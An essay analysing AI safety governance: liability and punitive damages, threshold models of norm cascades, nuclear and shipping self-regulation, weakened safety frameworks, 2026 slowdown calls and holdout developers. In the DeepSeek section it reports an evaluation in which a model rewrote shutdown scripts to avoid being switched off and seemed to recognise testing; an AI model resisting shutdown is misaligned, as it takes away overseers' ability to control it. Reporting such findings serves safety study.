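The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs, because courts can't collect enough money after a disaster that bankrupts the developer. They can collect enough after a smaller accident, so if the conduct that caused it also risked a catastrophe, Weil would have them add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) to reflect that larger risk.

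Suppose releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a modest accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, for an expected catastrophic loss of $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost on average, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the modest accident, because the accident has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. If courts reduced the award for safer releases, the developer would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the accident.

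American courts would struggle to do this under existing law. They normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. If the modest accident cost $10 million, the award Weil proposes would be 100 times as large. Legislation could authorise such awards but could not remove the constitutional limit.

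The probabilities are also very uncertain. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the proper award would be $10 billion. Weil's supporters can reply that ignoring the risk sets its cost at zero, which is certainly wrong for a dangerous enough model.

The proposal works only if a smaller accident happens first, so, like the precursor view, it suits loss of control better than an engineered pandemic. A $1 billion award would also do little to deter a firm with $50 million. Weil favours compulsory insurance as well, which would make developers pay for some of the risk in advance, but the requirement would not bind an anonymous publisher.

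Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence is enough for the accidents themselves. Weil prefers strict liability because some dangerous AI behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. A court then couldn't name a reasonable precaution the developer omitted. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases, such as an open-weight model that helps defenders find security flaws more than it helps attackers. Some legislators have leaned towards Weil's view. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill that could hold developers liable for some injuries even if they had taken considerable care.

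Either kind of liability may discourage developers from testing their models for risks. A company that tests its model and finds a serious risk creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages if it releases the model anyway. Careful testing can also help a defendant prove reasonable care, so the net effect is uncertain. Ramakrishnan still considers the disincentive serious because society relies on developers to discover many of these risks. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks, rather than relying on lawsuits after harm occurs.

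## How safety norms spread among developers, and how they unravel

A developer with nothing to fear from a lawsuit may still care what its engineers, customers and rivals think of it, and norms work through that kind of concern. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity.

A norm differs from a habit in that people think they ought to follow it. Nobody would think less of a company for moving its model releases from Tuesdays to Thursdays, but other developers might if it stopped testing its models for help with biological weapons. If they would, testing is a norm. A law differs from a norm because the state can punish violations even if nobody disapproves of them. A practice can be both a norm and a legal requirement, as publishing a safety framework now is in California.

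Norms can't be observed directly, but they lead people to justify what they do. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the United States showed it recognised an emerging norm against land mines when it explained why it had to keep using them in South Korea. It still kept the mines, so a norm can exist without changing what a particular actor does. Likewise, a developer that skips its safety tests is no less dangerous because it apologises.

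### From a few adopters to a cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. In the first, emergence, campaigners persuade a few early adopters. In the second, the norm cascade, others imitate them because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. In the third, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, as they have with votes for women.

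A norm's rapid spread, or cascade, starts at a tipping point, which in the cases reviewed rarely came before a third of all states had adopted the norm. The campaign for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, about a third of the total at the time. Another 48 followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no pressure at home. A ban on land mines had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 that December.

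The one-third figure is a loose guide at best, because it comes largely from norms that succeeded, and scholars located the tipping points afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink say that no theory yet predicts when tipping will happen, and that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point.

A norm's effect also depends on who adopts it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban, whereas Britain and France, which produced them, probably helped start the cascade by joining. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. By the same reasoning, the critical developers in AI are those with the largest shares of the risk. A safety norm could look successful by the number of adopters, because almost every other developer had adopted it, and still leave most of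 the risk in place.

### Why one developer can stop a cascade

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how a cascade can depend on small differences between people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that threshold, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person.

In his example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

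In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r. After the first window breaks, r is 1%. In the original crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows. In the altered crowd, F(1%) is 1%, so the riot stops there.

The same reasoning applies to ten developers deciding whether to adopt a safety test, two of which will never do so.

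| Situation | Thresholds of the ten developers | Final adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, never, never | 8 |
| Nobody willing to go second | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, never, never | 1 |
| Two pioneers | 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, never, never | 8 |
| One developer waits for all the others | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, never, never | 7 |

When thresholds are evenly spread, the cascade happens despite the two holdouts. But if no developer is willing to be the second to adopt the test, seven that would have adopted it alongside others never do. A second pioneer brings in all seven, so one more careful developer can matter far more than its own share of the risk suggests. The developer that waits for all nine others supports the test in principle but, like the holdouts, never adopts it. Even the best outcome doesn't reduce the risk from the two real holdouts.

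Nobody can leave in Granovetter's basic model, but the same thresholds can show how a norm unravels. Suppose all eight willing developers have adopted the test, and each keeps it only while enough others do. The developer with threshold 3 gets a new owner and drops it. The developer with threshold 7 now sees only six others and drops it too, followed by those with thresholds 6, 5 and 4, which leaves three adopters. In this example, when one developer drops the test, every developer with a higher threshold follows, so losing the pioneer would end the practice.

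Real groups may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes cascades less sensitive to small changes in thresholds, since somebody may act on a whim and keep the cascade going. This is less likely in an industry of ten companies than in a crowd of 100.

### Experiments on tipping

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority has to be to overturn an established convention. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people earned money for agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on a norm, the researchers' confederates pushed for a different one. They failed when they made up less than 25% of the group and succeeded once they reached about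 that share.

A quarter of ten developers, rounded up, would be three, but the experiment differs greatly from the AI industry. The participants gained only by agreeing and had no reason to prefer either convention, whereas a company that skips a safety test saves time and money. The confederates also never wavered, because they had been instructed to hold out. A committed minority can also work against a safety norm, and three developers determined to release models untested might weaken one as effectively as three careful developers could build it.

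Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied why groups keep a norm that has become harmful to them. In their laboratory experiment, participants gradually came to prefer a new option, but anyone who switched before the others faced a penalty for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept the old norm even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits.

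An AI company that slows down alone suffers a similar loss, because customers leave for faster rivals. In the experiment, though, the last people to switch gained by joining the majority, whereas a developer may gain most from rushing when its rivals have slowed. The result therefore applies better to practices that are little burden once everyone uses them, such as a shared safety test, than to slowing down.

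### How nuclear operators pressed their laggards

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise their own standards, and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did this because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

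INPO sends teams, including staff on loan from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers, which makes a bad one embarrassing. The industry's insurer also considers the grades, so an operator with poor grades may pay more for cover.

This pressure did not always work. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its corporate culture had to change, and the company's two top executives left within months. Rees concluded that INPO could persuade its members partly because a regulator had the power to close their plants.

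American plants became more reliable over the following decade, but the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program improved more slowly than other firms. The contrast between the two programs still suggests that inspection and a credible threat matter more than a written code.

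Some AI leaders reason as the nuclear operators did. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's own incidents had been less severe.

Cooperation was easier for the nuclear operators because most were local monopolies, so sharing a safety lesson lost them no customers, and all of them answered to the same regulator. AI developers compete with one another across several countries. The US government can still be forceful. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. But that order applied to the company with the best safety grades, and no such order could recall openly released weights.

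In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a system closer to INPO's sharing of experience. Developers would report incidents, near misses and safety methods, and only those that contributed would receive others' reports. Kolt and colleagues expect outside scrutiny of these reports to push less cautious developers to invest more in safety. The exchange itself gives developers a reason to join only if they want to learn from others' reports.

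### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread among AI developers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. They included Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Shanghai AI Lab in China.

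Some of this was imitation. OpenAI justified some of its principles by citing similar documents from Meta and Anthropic, as Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how recruitment can also spread safety norms. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures. The mechanism is plausible for companies that compete for the same engineers, but it puts little pressure on a developer whose recruits don't care about safety.

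The timing doesn't prove a cascade, however. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which the Seoul pledges had set as a deadline. A shared deadline produces the same burst of adoption as companies copying one another. Legal duties in California and the European Union have since made it even harder to tell copying from responding to deadlines. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

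Better evidence comes from developers that could see the example but felt less of this pressure. In July 2026 DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, like Z.ai, still had not published a framework. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Three years after the first framework, most of the large American companies had adopted the practice, but several of the developers whose models anyone can download had not.

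Finnemore and Sikkink observe that a new norm has to compete with norms people already hold. In AI, one of these is openness. In a reply quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the institute's grading penalises open models, which let businesses add the safety controls they need. Mistral considers it a risk in itself for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe. A developer with this view may not be embarrassed by its low grade, and a norm has little influence on developers who feel no embarrassment.

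### Promises that depend on rivals

As safety frameworks spread, developers weakened the most demanding promise in them, which was to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped this pledge. Some cited what competitors were doing. Anthropic, which was the first to publish a framework, retreated from its pledge in the third version of its policy. The institute's reviewers thought these changes had undermined frameworks throughout the industry.

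All four companies still publish a framework, so the norm of having one has survived. Writing one takes little effort, but a company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier.

The retreat had begun earlier, with clauses about competitors. Williams and colleagues examined thirteen frameworks and found that at least six compared a model's risk, explicitly or implicitly, with what competitors' models or other available tools already made possible.

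| Company | First framework | What its framework provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones; would then press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | May adjust its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk; would announce it and stay more protective than the rival |
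| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Asks whether a model adds materially to public research and existing tools |

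These clauses spread from company to company much as the frameworks did. Anthropic's original policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks had no such clause. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and the other five companies published their own clauses between February and April 2025.

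The companies' justification is the weakest-link argument that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival offers an unprotected model. Google DeepMind's framework says that some protections have much less social value if only part of the industry adopts them.

Williams and colleagues reply that this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Each condition may fail. For example, an amateur may know only the famous chatbots or lack the computers to run an open-weight model.

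The justification fails more clearly for accidents and loss of control, because every developer adds a separate chance of disaster. In the five-developer example, E had a yearly risk of 5% and the others 0.5% or less. Suppose A, B, C and D respond to E's weak safeguards by relaxing their own until each has a risk of 2%. Each could still truthfully say that it was more protective than E. But the average risk of the five would rise from 1.18% to 2.6%, and the total risk would more than double, from 5.85% to 12.4%, even though E's own practices had not changed.

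Small steps can have a similar effect. If ten developers in turn each accept 5% more risk than the one before, the last runs 63% more risk than the original baseline, though no single step looks reckless. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They contrast it with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Standards can fall when developers compare themselves with their weakest rival, and the European rule prevents this by comparing each new system with good practice.

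A company that wants to use its clause must also judge its rival correctly, which is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and commercial pressure would encourage it to conclude that the competitor was careless. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation before it uses its clause, but Coggins and colleagues found that its framework lets the chief executive overrule its safety advisers.

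The law gives companies some reason not to weaken their safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would struggle to convince a court that the danger was unforeseeable. But the EU's code of practice seems to allow some comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights, so official rules could also entrench the practice.

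### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

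Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute found that all these endorsements were heavily conditional. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop simultaneously, on identical terms that outsiders could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause.

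Amodei's September 2026 essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democracies and an agreement with authoritarian governments, depended on other companies and governments. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies soon voiced support.

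On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". Unlike INPO's members, the signatories had no established inspectorate of their own, and the accord referred only vaguely to future laws.

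Two months later Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's wish to pace AI development as well. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

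Embedded evaluation looks like a norm in its emergence stage. One company adopted it without waiting for the rest, and five others have signed a document in favour of something similar. If a second company gives evaluators the same access before any law requires it, that will be evidence that the norm is spreading.

Developers' commitments to slow down are still mostly conditional. Anthropic's delay is an exception, since the company bore the burden alone, but it was a small one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It is also hard for a norm to take hold before people agree on what would violate it, and the leading advocates disagree about what developers should do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants AI research and development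 to pause as soon as possible, to allow time for negotiations with China.

Conditional statements can still be useful because they reveal how many others must slow down before a developer will. Suppose eight of ten developers would each slow down if the other seven did. None will start alone, but a verified agreement could bring in all eight at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, which he thought would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Groups in laboratory experiments that escaped a harmful norm mostly did so after reaching that kind of shared understanding.

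If the eight instead insist that all nine others slow down, the two holdouts can block any agreement. The calls of mid-2026 come close to this because they require China's participation. None of the accord's six signatories is Chinese.

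## What happens to developers left outside the norms

Even a widespread norm leaves some developers outside it. Optimists about diffusion argue that a small group of outsiders is easier to deal with than a large one. A company that skips a safety test attracts little notice when most of the industry skips it too, but the last two companies to skip it are conspicuous. A regulator can also concentrate on a small group. An agency with enough staff to examine two developers thoroughly each year could examine each of eight outsiders only once every four years, but could examine each of two outsiders every year.

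Outsiders may also lose customers, engineers and partners. A bank whose other suppliers all test their AI agents can easily drop the one that doesn't. Engineers who care about safety can work elsewhere, and partners may not want to share the blame for an accident.

This pressure lowers total risk only if the outsiders give in to it. They may not, because the developers easiest to persuade have already joined. They may also gather where no authority can reach them. The history of smoking is a test of the first worry, and merchant shipping is a test of the second.

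### Whether the last smokers are the hardest to move

As smoking declined in rich countries, some researchers proposed the hardening hypothesis, which predicted that the remaining smokers would be more addicted and less willing to quit because those who found quitting easy had already done so. If it were right, taxes and smoking bans would gradually stop working, and health services would have to treat the remaining smokers individually.

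Kulik and Glantz (2016), in *The smoking population in the USA and EU is softening not hardening*, compared surveys from American states between 1992 and 2011 and from 31 European countries between 2006 and 2012. For each one-point fall in the smoking rate, the share of smokers who had tried to quit in the past year rose by 0.55 points in the United States and stayed about the same in Europe. Average consumption among smokers fell by 0.32 cigarettes a day in the United States and 0.22 in Europe. At the American rates, a state where smoking fell from 25% to 15% would see the share of smokers trying to quit rise by 5.5 points and their average consumption fall by about three cigarettes a day, a pattern Kulik and Glantz call softening.

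Later research mostly agrees. In *Smokers Increasingly Motivated and Able to Quit as Smoking Prevalence Falls*, Harris, Martin and colleagues (2022) examined three earlier reviews and ten studies that had repeated the same survey over several years. All three reviews and nine of the ten studies found no hardening in the general population. In the Australian state of Victoria, the share of smokers classed as hard-core (highly dependent and unwilling to quit) fell from 17.2% in 2001 to 9.1% in 2016. Across Australia between 2001 and 2010, though, the hard-core share stayed at 13.7% among worse-off smokers, while it fell from 9.3% to 6.7% among better-off ones.

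Plurphanswat and Rodu (2016), in *Is the smoking population in the United States really softening?*, challenged the American result. According to the R Street Institute's *The robust public-health case for tobacco harm reduction*, the link between fewer smokers and softer smokers shrank and lost statistical significance after adjusting for lasting differences between states and for their tobacco policies. Harris and colleagues left this reanalysis out of their review, partly because of possible competing interests and partly because tobacco policies may cause the softening, so adjusting for them could hide it. That is a fair objection to adjusting for policies, but not to adjusting for lasting differences between states, since a state with few smokers may always have had lighter ones. The Victorian figures avoid this problem by following one state over time. The reanalysis weakens the evidence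 for softening but is not evidence of hardening.

Some evidence does point to hardening. *Patterns and Characteristics of Nicotine Dependence Among Adults With Cigarette Use* cites a US comparison in which dependence became more common among nicotine users between 2001–2002 and 2012–2013, although the survey methods changed in between. *Did hardening occur among smokers in England from 2000 to 2010?* notes that quit rates in American clinical trials fell between 1975 and 1998. Those trials enrolled people who had sought help, and one of the reviews that Harris and colleagues examined found hardening only in that group. Clinics can therefore see harder cases each year even while smokers in general become easier to persuade.

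The surveys also rely on what smokers say about themselves, and they leave out homeless people and people in institutions, groups that include many of the heaviest smokers.

The most likely explanation is that two effects work in opposite directions. When the smokers most willing to quit do so, those who remain are less willing on average. But the taxes, bans and disapproval that led the first group to quit also affect everyone who still smokes, and this second effect seems to have been at least as strong as the first.

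A result from millions of smokers may not hold for a dozen companies. Kulik and Glantz cite estimates that 8 to 16% of smokers are hard-core. In a country with ten million smokers, that is about a million people, and most of the harm from smoking still comes from the others. The same share of a dozen developers is one or two companies, and those could account for most of the catastrophic risk. Developers outside the norms could become more careful on average while the most dangerous one didn't change.

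The incentives differ too. Smokers damage their own health, and many want to quit, but a developer that skips a safeguard may profit while other people bear the risk. The developer may also gain users whom its more careful rivals turn away, whereas a smoker gains nothing when a neighbour quits.

### Whether the holdouts in AI are softening

The three companies that received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. DeepSeek seemed hard to bring within the norms. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese safety commitments and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the pledges made in Seoul. According to Axios, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral all ignored the institute's 2026 survey.

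Then DeepSeek moved. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned but had no power to revise. On 3 December DeepSeek released a risk policy of its own, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers:

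| Tier | Model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below DeepSeek's red lines |

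TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek must test open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its online service, because other people could run them that way. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

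The policy is weaker than its top tier suggests, because its thresholds depend on what other developers have released. When another developer releases a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that would have needed committee approval can drop into the lowest tier without becoming any safer. Safety frameworks with clauses about competitors have the same weakness. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested, so a similar model would probably need only the ordinary assessment.

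It is also unclear how much DeepSeek's conduct has changed. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a newspaper report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DIGITIMES also described Chinese firms as keeping such results private to avoid unsettling the market. If the report was right, part of the change in 2026 is that DeepSeek now discloses work it previously did in private.

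Other Chinese developers still disclose little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises research by the firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models released by nine leading companies since 2021. Only 31 had published safety results that researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those had them by launch. The count starts years before safety frameworks existed and can't detect private testing, so it is a better measure of openness than of care. There are newer signs of change, including a safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence at Kimi, Moonshot AI's model line, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026.

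The reasons for these changes are hard to separate. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which suggests that the practice reached the company through Chinese organisations. But the state was also pushing for such changes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a government think tank that tests AI models expanded its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks.

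### Outsiders that lack contact and outsiders that refuse

A developer may be outside a norm because it lacks the methods, staff or testers to follow it, or because it understands the norm and rejects it. Training, free tools and a local organisation able to run the tests can help developers that lack the means, but will do little to change those that reject the norm.

Lack of contact with foreign safety researchers explains less about Chinese developers than an outsider might expect. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese researchers published 50 to 60 AI safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, and that researchers at one event credited American and British groups as their inspiration. But companies may not use what researchers know. Interviewees in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) said that leading Chinese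 laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Several also argued that American chip export limits leave these laboratories with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, some developers outside the norms lack means more than willingness.

Mistral, which objected to the index's treatment of open models, is closer to a developer that rejects the norm. Explaining safety frameworks to it again would not answer that objection.

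From a distance, it is easy to confuse a developer that rejects safety norms with one that has not yet adopted them. In July 2026, DeepSeek's silence towards an American institute could have looked like rejection, but by November the company had paid a Chinese organisation to test its model. A government that had treated DeepSeek as hostile to safety in the summer might have cut off the contact that helped. If a developer really does refuse, someone has to be able to penalise it.

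### Ships that choose their own regulator

Shipowners can choose which country's rules apply to a ship by registering it in that country. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country that registers ships for foreign owners, who may want lower taxes, cheaper crews or less inspection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. If one country tightens its rules, owners can switch their ships to another register with only paperwork.

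In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors apply international safety conventions even to a ship whose flag state never ratified them. If they find serious faults, they can detain the ship until the owner repairs them.

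The members also use the shared results to decide which ships to inspect. They place flags on white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years. Under rules in force since 2011, they inspect high-risk ships about twice a year and low-risk ships every two or three years. They can ban a ship from all their ports after repeated detentions if its flag ranks poorly.

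Detentions fell from about 9% of inspections in 2001 to about 3% in 2010, and have stayed at roughly 3 to 4% since. The ships calling at these ports had probably improved, because better targeting alone would have led inspectors to board more bad ships and raised the rate. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found direct evidence of improvement in Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001, where an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63%. Ship losses have fallen even further, from more than 200 large ships a year worldwide in the early 1990s to the 26 that the insurer Allianz counted in 2023, but much of that drop is due to better navigation and newer ships.

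Some flags of convenience also improved. Owners had a reason to prefer a flag that brought fewer inspections, so registries had a reason to turn bad ships away. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years.

Some of the worst ships did not improve, however. Hundreds of ageing tankers now carry oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran, often under obscure or false registrations. Many sail past the coasts of Paris Memorandum members without calling at their ports, and international law gives coastal states only limited power to stop a passing ship. Port inspection therefore did much less to improve ships that could trade elsewhere than ships that had to enter the inspectors' ports.

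### What could serve as a port for AI

A published model can cross a border as a file, so inspectors can't detain it as they would a ship. They would need some other checkpoint that a developer or its users can't easily avoid.

| Possible port | Who has to pass through it | How they could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Developers that sell there | Publish weights without selling anything |
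| Advanced chips and data centres | Developers training a new model | Use smuggled or domestic chips |
| Websites that host weights | Users looking for a popular model | Download it from copies elsewhere |
| Companies that rent out computing | Users without powerful machines | Run a smaller model at home |

Each of the three failing companies has staff and offices within at least one government's jurisdiction. Mistral is based in the European Union, which leads in AI safety regulation, and still came last. But a home government is more like a flag state than a port state, since it may be reluctant to burden a company it is proud of. The Paris Memorandum avoided that conflict of interest because its members inspected other countries' ships. The nearest equivalent would be for governments to test foreign models before allowing their sale, share the results, and test developers with bad records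 more often. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, which provides a legal basis for part of this. Such a scheme would still put little pressure on a company that gives its weights away and earns its money at home.

Chips look more promising, because every developer needs large amounts of computing power to train a frontier model. But while a shipowner can free a ship detained after a port inspection by repairing it, a Chinese laboratory can't regain access to chips under current American export controls by testing its models better. If the Asia Society's interviewees are right, the controls may even reduce testing. A system modelled on port inspection would supply chips to developers that passed inspection. Governments that restrict chips for military reasons would be unlikely to agree to that, and no chip control affects weights that are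 already public.

The last two rows of the table concern users instead of developers. The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, so many people run them through a hosting company, which could screen requests and check its customers. Such screening would catch careless or poorly equipped users, but a determined attacker with money could avoid it by buying the processors.

### Where refused users go

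Attackers already use models outside the careful companies' control. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency explained that hacking software had become cheaper to use with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The resellers provide unauthorised access to models that developers offer only as a service. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets also sell models with their safeguards already broken.

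When access to a model is resold, the developer still runs the model, so it can look for suspicious accounts, check its customers more strictly and cut a reseller off. Better practice at careful companies can therefore block some of this access, but nobody can cut off access to open weights that have already been downloaded.

Attackers may have chosen these models for their price alone, so the agency's finding does not prove that refusals drove them there. A developer's own records can't settle the question either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. If Anthropic recorded fewer attacks, it could be because attackers gave up, switched to other models, or both.

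How many attacks refusal prevents depends on how many attackers switch to another model and how capable that model is. Suppose careful developers refuse 100 would-be attackers and 60 of them turn to an unguarded model. If that model makes each attack half as likely to succeed, refusal prevents 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. If the unguarded model is just as capable, refusal prevents only 40%. The same safeguards therefore prevent fewer attacks as open-weight models catch up.

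Reducing the number of developers outside the norms does little to stop attackers while any capable unguarded model remains available. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If six of them stopped, an attacker could still download the seventh company's model.

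## How better safety at some developers can raise risk at others

A safeguard that only sends attackers to another model leaves the overall risk unchanged, but some critics think safety work can increase it. Safety work might let reckless developers take the lead, encourage careful ones to take bigger risks, bring dangerous systems to market sooner, or lead people to trust systems they shouldn't.

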